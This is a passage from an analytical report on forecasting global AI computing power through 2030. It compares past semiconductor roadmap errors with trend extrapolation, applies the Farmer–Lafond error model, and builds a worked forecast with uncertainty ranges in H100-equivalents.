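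Nvidia put its design effort into lower precision instead. At 8 bits, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200, so it counts as almost nine H100-equivalents, compared with the six that Dean's 16-bit forecast implies. The forecast was 50% too high for 16-bit speed and a third too low for 8-bit speed.

Dean also treated arithmetic speed as a good guide to future capacity for inference, or running trained models. Epoch AI has since built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a forecast of H100-equivalents can be accurate and still miss much of the growth in useful work.

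Spending has grown faster than Dean expected, although definitions of AI spending vary. If the $1 trillion is comparable with Dean's $600 billion, spending is up to two-thirds higher than forecast while computing power is only about a third higher, so each unit of computing power has cost more than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection, which was a simple extrapolation.

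In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds compute growth "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run. The group judged that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

The scenario's forecast for the number of chips was right, but by the main measure, AI progress as a whole had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, partly because seven of the fifteen concerned compute.

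Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each world region's share of AI computing power up to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work for the global total. Agreement between the two is therefore little extra evidence that either is right.

### Will growth slow after 2028?

Several recent forecasts have compute growth slowing towards the end of the decade, for three different reasons.

Dean's reason is that once AI chips use a large share of advanced logic wafers, their designers can no longer increase output by taking wafers from phone and PC makers, and need new factories. A factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Dean expected annual growth in chip output to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. With efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, annual output of computing power would grow 4.8-fold in three years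 instead of 11-fold.

A second reason applies only to the leading AI companies. Their compute has grown faster than the world total because their share of it has risen, which can't continue once that share is large. Epoch AI points out that their growth would then depend on total production, which would have to speed up to keep model training on its current path. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most a quarter of those running. Dean forecast that the leading company's share would grow about 1.5-fold a year. If the three companies' combined share grew at that rate from a quarter, they would be using every AI chip in the world by about the middle of 2029, so their growth has to slow before then even if chip production doesn't.

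The third reason is money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses OpenAI's own projections of what it will spend on compute up to 2030. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The paper then converts compute into a forecast of AI ability, using the length of tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability:

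future growth in task length = (past growth in task length / past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

Growth here means the rate of doubling. If compute and task length have both been doubling twice a year, and compute slows to doubling once a year, the formula has task length doubling once a year too. The slowdown therefore depends entirely on the spending plan of a customer, OpenAI, which can revise it much faster than the industry can build a factory. The calculation includes no limit on transistors or factories.

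In the newest large revision, in November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators 11 days after its previous version. According to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), the 2026 figure hardly changed, but the forecast fell 19% for 2027, to $627 billion, 28% for 2028 and 41% for 2029.

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI accelerator spending in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion. Spending would now grow about 14% a year from 2027 to 2030, compared with about 26% implied by the previous version. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centres, none of which is a problem with making chips.

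The effect on computing power is much smaller than the headline spending cut. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of the total area of logic silicon in accelerators shipped from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%, according to TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. 456X Semi-AI, an investment newsletter, attributes most of the spending cut to falling prices for memory and for Nvidia's chips. Converting the new spending figures into chips at the old prices would therefore greatly underestimate computing power in 2030.

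## How much uncertainty should roadmap error add to a compute forecast?

If past errors are a guide, a forecast of AI computing power for 2030 could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, or by a factor of three if one supplier's problems affect several inputs at once. Most of that uncertainty is about how many chips factories will make. Roadmaps have mostly been more accurate than extrapolations of past trends, although the clearest comparisons all start in 2001.

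### Measuring errors on a log scale

The parts of a compute forecast multiply, so ratios measure their errors better than differences do. Suppose a chip runs at 4 GHz. Projections of 8 GHz and 2 GHz are both wrong by a factor of two, but the first misses by 4 GHz and the second by only 2. Logarithms treat them equally:

log error = ln(projected / actual)

A projection twice the actual value has a log error of +0.69, and one half the actual value has a log error of −0.69. Log errors add when quantities multiply. If a forecast has a log error of +0.3 for the number of chips and −0.2 for their speed, its log error for total compute is +0.1.

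The table inverts the ratio for sizes and prices, where lower is better, so a positive error always means the projection was too optimistic.

| Quantity | Projection | Horizon (years) | Log error | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density implied by feature size | 1994 roadmap | 7 | −0.65 | 1.9 |
| Clock rate | 2001 ITRS | 4 | +0.31 | 1.4 |
| Clock rate | 2001 ITRS | 9 | +1.16 | 3.2 |
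| Clock rate | 2001 ITRS | 15 | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Gate length | 2001 ITRS | 15 | +0.80 | 2.2 |
| Processor half-pitch | 2001 ITRS | 15 | +0.17 | 1.2 |
| DRAM half-pitch | 2001 ITRS | 15 | −0.20 | 1.2 |
| Processor transistor density | 2001 ITRS | 15 | +0.13 | 1.1 |
| DRAM density | 2001 ITRS | 15 | +0.35 | 1.4 |
| DRAM price | 2001 ITRS | 15 | −0.42 | 1.5 |
| Density gain of a new process | TSMC N3, Samsung 3 nm | 1–3 | +0.27, +0.26 | 1.3 |
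| Chip supply and sales | eight projections, 2023–25 | 1–2.5 | −0.92 to +0.22 | up to 2.5 |

The clock-rate error grew by roughly 0.15 for every year of horizon after 2005. Errors grow in proportion to the horizon when the projected growth rate is wrong. If the rate is right and the errors come from random good and bad years, they partly cancel and grow only with the square root of the horizon.

The eight supply projections have a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.54 in natural log units, or a factor of 1.7, at an average horizon of about 1.4 years. The 2001 ITRS projection of transistor density was much closer after fifteen years. A forecaster therefore shouldn't apply the same annual error rate to every input.

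### The Farmer–Lafond model

Too few roadmap forecasts have been scored to show how errors normally grow with the horizon. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how forecast errors grow in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using price and cost histories for 53 technologies that were getting cheaper. Most are chemicals, but the set includes transistors, DRAM and hard disks.

In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

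yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the log cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the cost keeps falling from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest log cost and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead.

If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is about:

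K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, or average growth rate, which carries into every year of the forecast. The two are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Epoch AI's chip sales data start in 2022, so in a four-year forecast, uncertainty about the growth rate adds about as much variance as the shocks during those four years.

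Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each point in the historical data. They used only the previous six years of data (m = 5) to forecast every later year on record, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size.

They attribute the extra error to autocorrelation, which means that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. In the corrected model, a share θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year, and the variance becomes:

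K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. The values measured for individual technologies averaged only 0.25, so 0.63 may also compensate for other flaws in the model.

The next table applies the corrected formula to their three computer technologies, using each one's whole history to estimate the drift. The last three columns show one standard deviation as a factor by which to multiply or divide the forecast. The outcome should fall within that range about two-thirds of the time.

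| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | K | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 11 |

These ranges are much wider than those for most of the other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that K rises with the rate of improvement, at about three-quarters of the drift, so faster progress is usually less predictable. They also found that progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast, though they had less data at those horizons.

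### Did the 2001 roadmap beat extrapolation?

DRAM allows a direct comparison because the 2001 ITRS projected its cost and Farmer and Lafond measured its trend. Adding the profit margin back to the roadmap's projected cost for 2016 gives $5.55 per gigabyte. In July 2016, a one-gigabyte DDR4 chip sold for an average of $3.63 (Shilov, 2016, *Price Check Q3 2016*).

| Forecast for 2016 | Starting price per gigabyte | Yearly fall | Forecast price | Log error |
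|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 ITRS as published | $1,020 | 29% | $5.55 | −0.42 |
| ITRS rate, market price of late 2001 | $200 | 29% | $1.31 | +1.02 |
| Farmer–Lafond trend, market price of late 2001 | $200 | 36% | $0.29 | +2.52 |

The published figure was accurate partly because its starting price was inflated, so it is fairer to start both forecasts from the market price. The forecast using the roadmap's rate was then too optimistic by a factor of 2.8, and the one using the historical trend by a factor of 12.

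The trend forecast had this result even with some hindsight. DRAM went on sale in 1970, so Farmer and Lafond's 37-year price history must include several years after 2001. The price decline later slowed. Bergal (2020) found that DRAM prices fell about 36% a year over the long run, but only 15% a year from 2010.

The model's forecast range was wide enough to include an error this large. Over the 14.5 years from late 2001 to July 2016, its standard deviation for DRAM is 2.3 in natural log units, or a factor of ten. The one-standard-deviation range is therefore $0.03 to $3.00, and the actual price was a little above it. The 95% range runs from less than a cent to $28, which is too wide for most planning.

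The 2001 roadmap was also more accurate than the recent trend for clock rates (an error of +1.93 versus +3.76) and for the density implied by DRAM half-pitch (−0.40 versus +1.2).

These three comparisons are weak evidence for roadmaps in general. All the extrapolations began at the end of an unusually fast decade, so anyone who expected a slowdown would have beaten them. The roadmaps of the early 1990s did not have this advantage, because they extrapolated a three-year cycle and missed the acceleration.

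An industry plan was also more accurate than extrapolation in a more recent case. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024. Repeating that growth in 2025 would have given about 97,000 wafers a month, which is 40% too high, while TSMC's plan to double capacity was only about 7% too high. But TSMC's plan from five months earlier was too low by almost half.

Combining two extrapolations doesn't reduce forecast error much. A common alternative to projecting costs over time is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

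Farmer and Lafond recommend using their method alongside expert opinion. For compute forecasts, that could mean taking the central estimate from current industry plans and setting the range from past errors. Industry plans contain information about factories and products that price histories lack, but they rarely include a realistic range.

### A worked forecast for 2030

The following example forecasts the AI computing power running at the end of 2030, in H100-equivalents. It counts only chips sold from 2027 to 2030, since older chips would add less than a tenth.

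If current growth holds, companies will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 13 million chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents each. That ratio matches Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 800,000 chips and 2 million H100-equivalents. If sales grow 28% a year, companies will sell about 100 million chips in the four years. The 28% rate is between the 25% Dean expects once AI chips need new factories and the 41% implied by TSMC's packaging plan for 2028.

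Speed per package grew 44% a year from the H100 to Rubin at constant 16-bit precision. Applying that rate to the average chip sold gives 7.5 H100-equivalents per chip over the four years.

**Share in use.** About 80% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was running.

100 million × 7.5 × 0.8 = 600 million H100-equivalents

Each factor needs an error estimate. Later chips are faster and more numerous, so half of the computing power would come from sales in 2030, and the average unit of computing power would be sold 2.7 years after the end of 2026. Scaling the supply error of 0.54 at 1.4 years by the square root of the horizon gives 0.54 × √(2.7/1.4) = 0.75.

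For performance, five scores at similar horizons are usable: the two density claims in the table, Nvidia's early figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth, and Dean's forecast of Rubin's speed at 16 and 8 bits. Their root-mean-square error is 0.35, which scales to about 0.5. The Farmer–Lafond formula also gives 0.5 for transistor costs at this horizon.

No roadmap projects the share in use, but it depends mainly on the delay between selling a chip and turning it on:

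share running = (yearly growth in sales)^(−delay in years)

With 2.5-fold growth and a three-month delay, this gives the 80% figure for 2025. In the example, sales of computing power grow only 1.84-fold a year, so the share would be 86% with a three-month delay and 74% with a six-month delay. An error of 0.15 covers both.

If the errors are independent, their variances add:

σ² = 0.75² + 0.5² + 0.15² = 0.84, so σ = 0.91

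| Factor | Central value | Log error (σ) | As a factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, 2027–30 | 100 million | 0.75 | 2.1 | 67% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 7.5 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Share in use | 80% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Total | 600 million | 0.91 | 2.5 | 100% |

The one-standard-deviation range is about 240 million to 1.5 billion H100-equivalents, and the 90% range is about 130 million to 2.7 billion. Multiplying the three high values together would give a factor of 4.1 instead of 2.5, which overstates the uncertainty because independent errors are rarely all high at once.

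Error in the number of chips contributes most to the total uncertainty. Halving it would reduce the total from a factor of 2.5 to 1.9, while halving the error in performance would reduce the total only to 2.2. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study packaging, memory and factory construction before future transistors.

The square-root scaling assumes that the growth rates are about right. If the errors grow in proportion to the horizon, as they did for clock rates, the total error rises to a factor of 3.5.

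The supply projections were also too low on average, by a factor of about 1.5. Raising the central estimate by that much would be risky, because the largest errors date from 2023 and early 2024, when the industry was still adjusting to the AI boom. The last three projections were within about 25% of the outcome, and SemiAnalysis's latest large revision was downwards.

### When one problem affects several factors

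The factors in this example probably aren't independent, because a serious problem at TSMC could both reduce the number of chips and delay faster designs.

Suppose chip output and performance both stay at their 2027 levels in 2028 and then resume their growth a year late. The delay in output alone would cut the computing power sold by 20%, the delay in performance alone would cut it by 28%, and the two together would cut it by 42%. If each delay had a 10% chance, both would happen 1% of the time if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they had the same cause.

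For two factors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their product on a log scale is:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

| Correlation between number and performance | Total error as a factor | One-standard-deviation range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 300 million to 1.2 billion |
| 0 | 2.5 | 240 million to 1.5 billion |
| +0.5 | 3.0 | 200 million to 1.8 billion |

A negative correlation is possible because of how the industry counts chips. If designers put four dies in a package instead of two, each package is faster, but the same wafers yield fewer packages. A forecaster can avoid most of this effect by forecasting silicon area and performance per unit of area, as Dean did. The remaining correlation is more likely to be positive, so a factor of three is safer for a forecast that depends on one supplier.

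Changes in the share of chips in use can partly offset errors in the forecast number of chips. If factories make fewer chips than expected, data centres have more time to install them. If factories make far more, some chips will sit unused until power is available.

### How much the error estimates depend on the data

The root-mean-square error depends heavily on which projections are included. The seven fifteen-year scores for the 2001 ITRS in the first table give 0.82, or a factor of 2.3. Excluding clock rate lowers the error to 0.41, or a factor of 1.5. Adding the eightfold miss on DRAM bits per chip to all seven scores raises it to 1.06, or a factor of 2.9. Forecasters should choose the scores closest to the quantity they need before calculating the range.

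Those seven scores also aren't independent, because they come from one edition and several depend on the same assumptions about feature size. Later editions add little independent evidence, since they reused much of the same model. The errors in the supply projections aren't independent either, because a single boom in demand explains most of them.

Using one metric as a stand-in for another can cause errors as large as those in the hardware forecast. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used 8-bit computing power to estimate growth in agent capacity would have been off by 0.57 in natural log units, more than the error assumed above for performance per chip over almost three years.

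Roadmap error is hard to measure for some quantities, such as memory prices. High-bandwidth memory has no public market price, and the long-run DRAM series in Stanford's *Memory Prices* records the lowest listed retail price rather than what large buyers paid.

Even present computing power is uncertain, especially for individual companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The world total is better known, but it depends on the date the count covers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported over 15 million that January, while Epoch's later figure for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. The earlier count probably left out the last quarter, so using it as the year-end total would start a forecast about 25% too low.

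The Farmer–Lafond model may also understate the risk of sudden shocks, because its random shocks follow a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of more extreme shocks in their data, but Samsung's average memory price reportedly rose 146% in the first quarter of 2026. With a yearly K of 0.38, a rise that large in one quarter is more than five standard deviations from the trend and should almost never happen. By August, memory prices were back at 2007 levels, according to TechSpot. A forecast of computing power per dollar should therefore include a separate scenario for a memory shortage, because widening the main range enough to cover one would make the forecast useless in ordinary years.
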